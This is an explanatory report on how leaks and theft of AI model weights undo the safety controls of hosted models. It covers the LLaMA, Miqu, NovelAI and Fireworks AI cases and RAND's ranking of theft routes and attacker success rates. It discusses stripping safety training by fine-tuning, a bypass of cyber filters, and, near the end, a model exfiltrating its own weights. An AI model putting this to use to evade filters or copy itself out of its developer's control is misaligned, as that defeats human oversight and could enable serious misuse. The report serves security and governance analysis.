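# How leaks and theft of model weights reduce the governance advantage of hosted AI

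## What does a developer control by keeping a model's weights to itself?

The developer of an AI model can publish its weights, the file of numbers that determines how the model behaves, so that anyone can download and run the model. Or it can host the model, keeping the weights on its own servers and answering requests that people send in. A developer that hosts its model can see what people do with it, refuse some requests, shut out some users and switch the whole thing off. These controls are a large part of the safety case for hosting the most capable models, which can now help with cyberattacks and with research on dangerous pathogens. All of the controls depend on nobody else having the weights, because someone with a copy can run the model without going through the developer. The value of hosting therefore depends partly on how often copies get out and on which controls stop working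 when one does.

### What is in the file

A language model takes in text, performs a long series of multiplications and additions, and puts out more text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts them over an enormous number of examples until the output is good, and then they stay fixed. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, studied the release of weights in 2024 under a presidential order and defined them as the numerical parameters that determine a model's output for a given input. Running a model also takes computing power and code to order the calculations, but the weights contain what the model learned in training.

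Model weights can be copied like any other file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. The copy has the same abilities as the original because it consists of the same numbers, and the thousandth copy costs no more to make than the second. The large expenses are training the model, which the holder of a copy avoids, and running it. Running costs limit who can use a copy. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the risk of malicious actors repurposing the very largest models as concentrated among well-resourced actors, since serving and adapting such models takes hardware and expertise.

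An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. Users can reach a hosted model only through the servers of the developer or its partners, using a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Some arrangements fall in between, such as giving the weights to a few vetted researchers. The most important line for control is the one that *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws at the point where the weights become publicly available, because the developer can no longer intervene after that.

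### Access without possession

*Structured Access* (Toby Shevlane, 2022) was the first worked-out proposal for letting people use a model without giving them a copy. AI researchers at the time were debating "publication norms", meaning which results, code and models a laboratory should publish and which it should hold back. Shevlane thought this framing overlooked that a trained model is a tool as well as a file that people can inspect and pass on. A developer can let people use the tool in certain ways while keeping the file. He compared this to laboratories that screen orders for DNA before printing it.

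He argued against relying on selective publication because a user who knows too little can't use the technology at all, while one who knows enough to use it can use it for anything. He gave the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Anyone determined enough could find a substitute for the missing code online. A developer also can't take back information it has shared, and the recipient can pass it on.

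Shevlane divided the controls in structured access into two groups. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the system, or building their own version of it, to get around the use controls. He placed defenses against theft from the developer's servers in the second group, among the obvious preliminary measures. Yet every use control described below depends on these defenses, because each assumes that people can reach the model only through the developer.

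### The controls, one at a time

A person who wants help making a virus more dangerous can describe the work as vaccine research. This cover story is plausible because, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, so the harmful request and the legitimate one can look alike. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has documented its controls on one hosted model, Claude Fable 5, in unusual detail, so that model is a convenient test case.

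A developer that keeps its model's weights to itself can check who uses the model. Developers now reserve their least restricted biology access for users they have vetted. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants for a verifiable identity, an institutional affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, and Anthropic has a similar scheme. An impostor would need a real laboratory's credentials or a convincing imitation of them. User checks are still far from complete. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it cut off all users. Someone with a leaked or stolen copy of the weights can use the model without passing any of the developer's checks.

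Without special access, the person can still ask the ordinary service the question, but classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check the model's input and output for dangerous content. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, they run on every request to Fable 5 and also check the files and search results that the model reads. When a classifier detects a virology question of the kind Anthropic considers dual-use, a weaker model normally answers instead of Fable 5.

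None of this filtering is in the weights. Anthropic also offers the model to a small number of trusted partners as Claude Mythos 5, with some of the filters lifted, and its *System Card* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same underlying weights. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore have the unfiltered model, which Anthropic judges can significantly help well-resourced actors who want to do biological or chemical harm. Publishing the filters along with the weights would add little protection. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such external tools trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

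A patient user can split a harmful project into forty questions that each look harmless, and a filter that judges one exchange at a time may pass them all. Monitoring across exchanges can help detect this. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that the company would keep all traffic for models of this class for 30 days, including traffic through partners' platforms, partly to catch attacks that operate across many requests. Monitoring also gives investigators records to examine afterwards. If the weights leak or are stolen, the developer can't see the questions people ask a copy running on their own machines. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* emphasizes that the developer also can't trace a particular misuse of such a model back to its source.

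If monitoring finds a problem, the developer can ban the user or limit their requests. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend or end biology access at its sole discretion. A ban works because the user can't get the same model elsewhere, although a second account is the usual way around it. It has no effect on someone who holds a copy of the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes the same point, that the developer loses the ability to limit requests, investigate abuse and revoke access for every downloaded copy.

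Later fixes matter because developers make mistakes at launch. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity filters. Within about two weeks Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Fixes can also loosen restrictions. At launch Fable 5 blocked almost everything to do with biology. In August Anthropic retrained the filter to stop turning away students and doctors, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. When a 2025 update made the hosted model GPT-4o excessively flattering, and outside evaluators found it encouraging self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A leaked or stolen copy of a hosted model likewise stays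 as it was when it was taken, so the developer's later fixes reach only its own customers.

Staged release means widening access step by step, so that problems show up while few people have the model. Anthropic gave the first model of this class to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies in April 2026, and opened a filtered version to the public in June. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations in security and biomedicine could apply for the less restricted version of its successor. If the weights escape, people can get the model without waiting for the later stages. But staged release is the only control on the list whose benefits outlast a leak, because a defender who used the early months to repair software still has the repaired software. An equivalent head start is harder to identify for the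 virus in the example, where defense means vaccines and stockpiles.

The last control is withdrawal. The US government's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, and the company announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it was removing both models for all users. Public access to Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic disputed the reasons for the order, but the episode was fairly convincing evidence that withdrawal works, since a product with hundreds of millions of users became unavailable almost at once. Anyone with a copy of the weights could have kept using the model throughout, so after a leak or theft, withdrawal takes the model away from people who follow the rules but not from those who hold a copy.

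### What stays in a copied model

If the person in the example instead had a copy of the weights and some rented computers, the model might still refuse to answer the virus question at first. Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, and that training changes the weights, so a copy of the model also tends to refuse. But the holder can remove this tendency by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on examples of the desired behavior. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists undoing safety training among the things malicious users can do with fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They expect that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at best make doing so onerous.

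Adding knowledge that a model never acquired is harder than removing its refusals. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, and Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which this substantially reduced what models knew about biological risks. One such filter took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Another team, however, found its version ineffective on gpt-oss. A company that wants to sell the same weights to biomedical researchers, as Anthropic does under the Mythos name, also has a strong commercial reason to leave biology in the training data. Nearly all of such a model's protection against the person in the example lies outside the weights file.

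### Escape, and what it takes away

An escape is any event that gives an unauthorized party usable weights. In a public leak, anyone can download the weights, as with Meta's LLaMA model in 2023. In a secret theft, one party obtains the weights and does not publish them. Distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, can copy much of the existing model's ability. It is not an escape because the weights stay with the developer, but developers guard against it too.

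After a public leak, the hosted service's filters restrain only people who can't run the leaked copy or don't bother to. The leak is also practically permanent, because, as NTIA observes, people who have downloaded the weights can keep sharing them by other means even if a distribution platform takes them down. After a secret theft, the API controls still work on everyone except the thief, so the person in the example still faces the classifier unless they work for the thief. But the thief may be the sort of actor the controls are meant to stop. Anthropic cites the US intelligence community's judgment, in its 2026 threat assessment, that several states likely maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs.

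To say how much an escape costs, one needs a measure of what hosting was worth. The governance advantage of hosting, G, is the difference between two expected harms:

G = (expected harm if the developer publishes the weights) − (expected harm if it hosts the model and the weights never escape)

"Expected" means that each possible harm is weighted by its probability. The definition follows the logic of what NTIA calls marginal risk, the additional risk that widely available weights bring compared with closed models and with other technology. It counts only the harm that hosting prevents, and hosting won't prevent all harm, since Anthropic itself doubts that any provider can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, the prompts that get past a model's safeguards. It also doesn't count blocking what people can already do with other tools. Several weaker models could also find the software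 flaws that Fable 5 found in the Amazon test, so stopping Fable 5 from finding them probably prevented very little.

G covers only harm, so it leaves out the benefits of open weights, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* says include private use, independent auditing and less dependence on a few suppliers. It also leaves out the objection, which Shevlane discussed in 2022, that hosting concentrates power in developers' hands.

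The discount, D, is the share of G lost, on average, to possible escapes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a model would lead to 100 units of expected harm, and hosting it with perfectly secure weights would lead to 30. Secure hosting would then prevent 70 units, which is G. If the chance of an escape raises the expected harm under hosting from 30 to 44, hosting prevents only 56 units, so D is 14/70, or 20%. The real figure depends on how likely an escape is, how early in the model's life it happens, and whether it is a leak or a theft.

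## What happened when model weights did escape?

The best-documented escape is that of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023 and offered its weights to researchers who applied for them. A week later anyone could download them. Only a handful of other escapes are publicly known, and the most useful thing to know about each is whether the copy that got out was held by the developer or by someone else.

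### LLaMA, March 2023

LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion weights. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI kept their newest models on their own servers at the time, but Meta wanted to let researchers study this one directly. It reviewed applications case by case and sent approved applicants a link to the files, under a license that ruled out commercial use. Each recipient then had a full copy, and Meta relied on them not to share it.

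On March 3, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a torrent of the models. People downloading a torrent share pieces of the files with each other, so the owner can't stop the sharing by shutting down a single server. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

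Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn, told The Verge that he had started downloading the torrent, seen that it would take more than 16 hours, and looked through the files that had already arrived. The leaker had carelessly left their personal download link from Meta in one of them, and it still worked. Presser announced this online, and Meta shut the link off within two hours. He took 90 minutes to put a full copy on Cloudflare, a hosting company that doesn't charge for outgoing traffic.

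The four models totaled about 235 gigabytes. On the code-sharing site GitHub, shawwn published a script to download them and reported that he got everything in 98 minutes. At that speed, a model with a trillion weights would take about seven hours, so the size of a modern model would not slow a leak much once somebody was willing to host the files.

Presser thought the leaker was an approved applicant, not a Meta employee. He expected Meta could identify the person by comparing the link in the torrent with the links it had sent out. Meta doesn't seem to have named anyone.

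Meta was fairly relaxed in public. In a statement quoted in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, it acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended its approach to releasing models as a balance between responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue open research.

Meta sent takedown requests, which ask a website to remove material on copyright grounds. Users had put copies on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, cautioned people against uploading more. Presser's script stayed on GitHub for over two weeks. On March 20 a contractor sent GitHub Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), and GitHub applied it to the original repository and every copy other users had made, 403 repositories in all.

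The websites complied with the requests, but this did not remove the torrent. Presser had pointed out in early March that the torrent would stay available and that determined people could get the model themselves. The requests mostly inconvenienced people who cared about the rules. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, argued at the time that bad actors would use the leaked copy while conscientious researchers respected Meta's copyright. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all," still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who went looking for it.

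### What people did with LLaMA

At first many users thought the model was bad. Presser traced the problem to the default settings in Meta's code, which made the model repeat itself. After changing a few settings, he judged the output close to that of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. One user reported running the largest version on a single data-center chip that cost $1.50 an hour to rent, and the computer scientist Simon Willison got the 13-billion-parameter version working on a laptop. On March 10, a week after the torrent appeared, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program for running the models on ordinary computers. Most tools for running models at home still use it.

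On March 6, Presser guessed that turning LLaMA into a personal version of ChatGPT would take a year or two. Before the end of the month, a Stanford team had trained the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions, put the resulting chatbot, Alpaca, online, and taken it down.

In The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023), the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that each widely distributed model carried another risk that somebody would discover a dangerous ability in it.

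Three months later Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta about the leak. Their US Senate (2023) letter is a good guide to the known harm, because they were making a case against Meta and would have used their worst examples. They noted that LLaMA would write a message from a fictitious son asking a parent for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. But they listed only two actual uses: people had generated profiles and automated conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Alpaca had given false and troubling answers before Stanford withdrew it. Alpaca wasn't a product of the leak, because Meta had meant academic researchers like the Stanford team to have the model. *Runaway LLaMA* describes a chatbot that users got to produce hate speech, but its maker said that he, too, had obtained his copy legitimately.

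No public account seems to connect the leaked weights with a serious crime or attack. In 2024, reports emerged that researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences had built a military tool on a Llama model. But by then Meta was publishing Llama weights for anyone to download, so the researchers would not have needed the leaked ones.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because misuse of a copied model is hard to trace. The senators asked what Meta had done to track the model's "distribution, repurposing, and end use," but it is hard to see how Meta could have tracked any of these. If the spam Ladish predicted did arrive, nobody could have told how much of it came from LLaMA rather than from the other models people were using.

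LLaMA was also not a very dangerous model to leak. It was about as good as GPT-3, which people could already use through OpenAI's API, and criminals were already misusing ChatGPT for malware and phishing, as the senators pointed out. The governance advantage of keeping LLaMA's weights private was therefore probably small. A leak would be much less likely to end as calmly if the model gave real help to someone making a pathogen.

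Meta soon stopped trying to restrict its models. In June 2023 VentureBeat reported that the company was moving toward a version for commercial use despite the senators' letter, and on July 18 Meta released Llama 2 to anyone who accepted the license. The leak had given the public a model of this kind about four and a half months earlier.

### Miqu, January 2024

On January 28, 2024, a user named "Miqu Dev" uploaded a language model with 70 billion weights to Hugging Face without explaining where it came from. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. The model used the same prompt format as the models of Mistral, a French AI developer. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, it equaled or beat Mistral's strongest open-weight model in most early tests, and in one benchmark it ranked second to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model. People began to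 suspect that the name stood for "Mistral quantized."

Within days, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model. VentureBeat printed his statement, which described the leaked version as quantized and watermarked. Mistral had quickly retrained Meta's Llama 2 to make the model, so it had something to offer its first few customers.

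Quantizing a model means storing each of its weights with fewer digits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, but only 35 at 4 bits, which a well-equipped home computer can handle. The rounding usually makes the model only slightly worse. Another user soon posted what people called an unquantized version of Miqu. This can only have been the same rounded numbers written out in the longer format, since nobody can recover the lost digits from the file alone. But the longer format is easier to fine-tune, and people were soon looking forward to improved versions. Quantizing the copies that customers receive therefore keeps the full-precision weights from a leaker, though in this case the quantized model was still one of the best that anyone could download.

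A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies a copy. The developer might adjust some of the weights in ways that hardly affect the output, or train the model to give an odd answer to a secret phrase. If each customer gets a different pattern, the developer can examine a leaked file and see whose copy it was. Mensch did not explain what kind of watermark Mistral had used, or whether it led the company to the customer, but he knew within about three days which customer the leak had come from.

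A watermark can do little else after a leak. It doesn't stop the model from running or help the developer find or delete copies. Its main value is probably as a deterrent, since a customer who knows that the developer can trace a leak has a reason to watch its staff. It did not deter this employee, who may not have known about it. In LLaMA's case, the personal download link left in the torrent could have served the same purpose by accident. A watermark in the developer's own master copy would only confirm that the file came from the developer and wouldn't help identify the person who took it.

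Mistral didn't ask Hugging Face to remove the model. Mensch's only known request was a joking comment on the page that the uploader "might consider attribution." Somebody else reported the model in a Hugging Face thread called *Ethical issue(s)*, arguing that leaving it up would discourage companies from sharing their work. The replies suggest that a takedown would have achieved little. One user promised to upload the model again if it disappeared, another was already sharing it as a torrent, and a third repeated a suggestion to "report your ethical considerations to my download folder." Another argued that Llama 2 would not exist if LLaMA hadn't leaked, which is hard to check, though Miqu could hardly have existed without Llama 2.

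Nobody seems to have reported any harm from Miqu either. Mistral lost some exclusivity on a model it had already replaced and that Mensch said it had distributed "quite openly." The episode is better evidence of the risk of giving weights to customers. Mistral had only a few customers at that stage, and one employee at one of them leaked the model.

### Two cases with thinner evidence

The leak at NovelAI, a subscription service that generates stories and anime-style pictures, is the only known case in which the leaked copy was probably the developer's own. The company sold access to its image model but did not release the weights. On November 12, 2022, its owner, Anlatan, complained to Google that somebody was distributing "leaked checkpoint" files (saved copies of a model's weights) through a notebook on Colab, Google's service for running code in a browser. The text of the complaint survives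 in a Japanese-language post on Hugging Face, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*. The complaint gives no cause for the leak, but most accounts attribute it to a break-in at the company the month before.

If those accounts are right, an intruder stole NovelAI's weights, which then leaked to the public. The complaint also suggests that the small company was still trying to get copies removed about five weeks later, from a service where users can set up a new notebook in minutes.

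The other case is Llama 3.1 405B, at the time the largest model Meta had made. *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, an issue of the GenAI360 newsletter, says the weights allegedly appeared on Hugging Face and 4chan on July 22, 2024, the day before Meta was due to publish them. It is unclear whose copy it was. If the report is accurate, one of the most capable models of its day escaped, but Meta lost only one day of control over a model it was about to give away. It would be misleading to count this leak as equal to the theft of a model meant to stay private.

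### Fireworks AI, October 2026

Fireworks AI runs models for other companies. More than 10,000 customers use its servers to run open-weight models or train their own, so some of the weights it stores belong to those customers.

On October 6, 2026, Fireworks discovered that somebody was using its internal credentials, the keys that give its own staff and software access to its systems. In its first bulletin, three days later, the company reported only that the intruders had reached some keys that customers had stored with it. A second intrusion began on October 23, when criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research machines. The next day they used the provider to get into the company's development machines and run a job of their own (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

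On November 9 Fireworks disclosed wider damage from the early October breach, which had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same bulletin, describes the last item as unfinished model weights belonging to a small number of customers.

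Whether this counts as an escape depends on details that Fireworks has not made public. Training software saves the weights at intervals so that a job can resume after a crash, and an "incomplete model" may be one of these saved copies. A model that is halfway through fine-tuning will usually run, and may be nearly as good as the finished one. If "incomplete" instead means half of a weights file, the file is useless. It also matters which models the customers were fine-tuning. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to serve open-weight models, according to its *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). If the unfinished models were customized versions of models like those, a thief gained some of the customers' private data and work, but little ability that wasn't already available for free.

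The intruders probably weren't after weights. Fireworks attributes the early October attack to a financially motivated group and places it in a wave of "LLMjacking," in which criminals steal the keys to a company's AI accounts and resell the access. Google investigators have seen this run up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. For a criminal who wants money quickly, access to a hosted model is easier to sell than a weights file because the buyer doesn't need any hardware. Someone who wanted the model's abilities without the developer's filters would have more reason to steal the weights.

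If the intruders did copy usable weights, the Fireworks case would be the only known secret theft among these episodes. No torrent appeared, and outsiders know about the intrusion only because Fireworks disclosed it. The company replaced credentials, told law enforcement and the affected customers, and moved some training jobs to a more isolated system. These steps may prevent another theft but can't recover anything already taken.

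The breach also extended beyond the data on Fireworks's own machines. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. The records contained other credentials, which led to a tampered software extension in Cursor's marketplace. A developer that places its weights with a hosting partner is similarly exposed to mistakes by the partner and the partner's suppliers, such as the cloud provider in the second intrusion.

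### Breaches that did not reach the weights

Reports of leaks and thefts at AI companies are more common than escapes of weights, and headlines don't always distinguish the two. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, April 2026) describes a group that got access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Gizmodo quoted Anthropic as saying it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through an outside vendor's systems. Anthropic's check on who could use the model had failed seriously. But the group was using the model on somebody else's servers and there was no sign that it had the weights, so Anthropic could still cut it off.

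A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had published about 500,000 lines of the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms and Major Source Code* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, covers both this mistake and what its title calls model theft. Neither event exposed model weights. The "theft" was distillation, in which Anthropic accused Chinese firms of using networks of accounts to extract Claude's abilities from its answers.

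An intruder also got into Suno, which makes a music generator, in November 2025. In a statement in Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code that reportedly details how the company*, Suno said the incident mainly involved outdated source code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face in July 2026 and reached some internal datasets and credentials. It reports no evidence of tampering with public models.

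These incidents make it hard to believe that AI developers are unusually good at keeping secrets, but they also suggest that weights are harder to leak by accident than code. Half a million lines of code take up perhaps 20 megabytes, which can slip into a software update unnoticed. A terabyte of weights is about 50,000 times larger, and a developer has no reason to store it near software packaged for customers. These differences give some protection against packaging errors, but much less against a patient intruder or someone who already has permission to copy the file.

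### Whose copy escaped

The table sorts the five cases by who held the copy that got out.

| Holder of the copy | Case | How it got out | Type of escape | What the owner or host did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensee | LLaMA, March 2023 | An approved applicant, it seems, shared it as a torrent | Public leak | Sent takedown requests; kept sharing models |
| Customer | Miqu, January 2024 | A customer's employee uploaded it to Hugging Face | Public leak | Confirmed the leak; asked for attribution |
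| Hosting partner | Fireworks AI customers' unfinished models, October 2026 | Criminals used Fireworks's internal credentials | Secret theft, if they copied usable weights | Replaced credentials; notified customers and law enforcement |
| Developer | NovelAI, 2022 | Probably a break-in | Theft, then public leak | Sent takedown notices |
| Unknown | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Files allegedly appeared online a day early | Public leak | Published the model as planned |

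LLaMA and Miqu, the two best-documented leaks, both came from copies that the developer had given to outsiders. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with 10 recipients and about 87% with 200. These numbers are invented, and in June 2023 the senators were still asking how many people Meta had approved. But small individual risks add up, so vetting each applicant carefully isn't enough when there are many of them.

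A developer that never hands out its weights avoids this problem, but employees, contractors and perhaps hosting partners can still reach the files, and outsiders can try to break in. LLaMA and Miqu are poor evidence of how often such attempts succeed, because their developers had shared the weights. The closest match is NovelAI, but in 2022 it was a small company that few governments are likely to have wanted to steal from. Its defenses and likely attackers were very different from those of Anthropic or OpenAI in 2026.

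No public leak of a leading hosted model's weights, such as those of GPT-4 or Claude, seems to have come to light. This is evidence that none has happened, because a public leak would be very hard to miss. Miqu appeared online with no stated origin, and users had more or less identified it within days. But the lack of known cases is hardly any evidence against secret theft, because a government that had copied a model would have every reason to keep quiet, and the developer might not know.

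## How can weights be stolen from a developer, and how well are they defended?

Some thefts may never be discovered, so a count of known cases can't show how well the leading developers guard their weights. Another way to judge is to compare their defenses with what attackers can do. RAND, a nonprofit research organization with long-standing ties to US national security, published *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), which grades defenses from security level 1 (SL1) to SL5 by how strong an attacker they can stop.

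*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended this scale to the techniques behind a developer's models, and the news reports of December 2026 graded OpenAI and Anthropic on it. The estimates behind the scale are expert opinions. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior people at leading AI companies and six government security specialists. They showed the experts draft scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where the experts could argue with each other. Where opinions differed, the team took a rough middle.

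### Who might try to steal weights

"Securing AI Model Weights" sorts attacks by the effort behind them, or operational capacity (OC). The same intelligence agency can appear in two classes, depending on how high a priority it gives the operation.

| Class | Typical attackers | Comparable effort | Level meant to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
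| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million, or one employee with access | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with state resources | SL5 |

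A disgruntled employee is in the same row as criminal gangs because defending against either takes about the same investment. The employee may have no budget but already has access to the developer's systems.

The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for the leading developers, because SL4 is the first level meant to defend against standard state operations. These operations are fairly common. *Securing AI Model Weights* estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 a year, and cites a Washington Post report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Only a handful of targets face state operations with billion-dollar budgets.

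It is hard to know how much effort a government would put into stealing a leading model, but $10 million would be a bargain compared with training one. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and both are now old models. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) warned on December 2, 2026 of undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies that threaten current encryption. This gives governments a newer motive for theft, and one that wanted those discoveries might try to steal the research notes or a model that could make the discoveries again.

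### The routes to the weights

Nevo and colleagues list 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. Four of the categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code on the developer's machines, taking over somebody's login, defeating the system that checks logins, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding an extra copy of the weights in a less secure place. Attackers can also tamper with software and equipment that the developer buys, get physical access to its machines, listen in on its networks, bribe or extort its staff, or send their own people to apply for jobs there.

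The remaining category is specific to AI. It includes flaws in machine learning software and model extraction, which means working out a model's weights from its answers. It also includes distillation, though distillation does not take the weights out of the developer's control.

The vast majority of these routes have been used in real attacks, though not necessarily against AI developers. A few advanced routes are included because several experts said that secret examples exist, and some AI-specific ones because most of the experts who commented thought they were likely to emerge.

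The experts then estimated how likely an attacker of each class would be to succeed by each route. The table gives a selection.

| Route | Professional hacker (OC2) | Criminal group or insider (OC3) | Standard state operation (OC4) | Top-priority state operation (OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving employees | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
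| Finding a less secure extra copy | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Going through a supplier's services or equipment | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing or recruiting an employee | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Model extraction | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Armed break-in | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

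The experts were estimating attacks on an average technology company with the commonplace defenses of SL1. They counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, for example by stealing a password, so the scores don't mean that a criminal group that tricks an employee will usually get the weights. If a theft takes three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, all three work about a third of the time. But an attacker who fails at one step can try again or take another route, and several attackers may be trying at once. The scores are most useful for comparing attackers and routes with each other.

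Some routes are realistic only for states. The full table lists nine on which criminals and insiders score in the lowest band while states score higher, although the accompanying text gives the number as eight in one place and about a dozen in another. These routes include armed break-ins, planted employees, and picking up signals that leak from hardware. A company that has prepared only for criminals may have done nothing about them.

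The experts agreed fairly well about what amateurs and criminals can do, but much less about what states can do. Nevo and colleagues give several reasons to think their estimates are too low. Most long-running intrusions by sophisticated groups go undiscovered for years, and many national security experts told the researchers that the vast majority of the big state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state can also reuse tools it has already built, so one more theft costs it less than the budgets in the table suggest.

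The scores date from 2024, and AI models have since become much better at hacking. A small group can probably now carry out attacks that used to take a larger one, as the AI-run break-in at Hugging Face suggests. Developers can use the same models to find and fix security flaws in their own systems, so it is unclear whether attackers or developers have gained more.

The 2024 list also leaves out the possibility that a model copies its own weights out of the company. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 includes this "self-exfiltration" among eight ways the model might contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic judged the overall risk from the eight to be very low but not negligible. Its staff used the model heavily for their own work. A model that writes and runs code inside the company has some of an employee's access, so many of the defenses against insiders should help against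 it too.

### What the five levels require

A developer reaches SL1 mostly by using modern cloud services and setting them up properly. At SL2, it applies the industry's best practices everywhere. It keeps the weights only on servers, encrypts them, and logs what people do with them. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2, but its SL2 measures don't cover them.

SL3 starts from the more pessimistic assumption that the attacker already has access or abilities the developer doesn't expect. Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the most sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. An elite outside team with access to the designs and code tries to break in. The developer also uses two independent layers of security, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights.

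At SL4, the developer protects the most critical points with specialized hardware instead of relying on software and general-purpose hardware. It has four independent layers of security, vets its investors, and puts preventing leaks ahead of its other goals. SL5 takes eight layers and protection equivalent to what the US government requires for top secret intelligence. In 2024, *Securing AI Model Weights* judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

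The definitions are weaker than the labels might suggest. An SL4 system "can likely thwart most standard operations" by leading state groups, but many could still succeed if the top nations run more than 100 such operations a year. SL5 requires only that someone "could plausibly" claim the system stops most top-priority operations.

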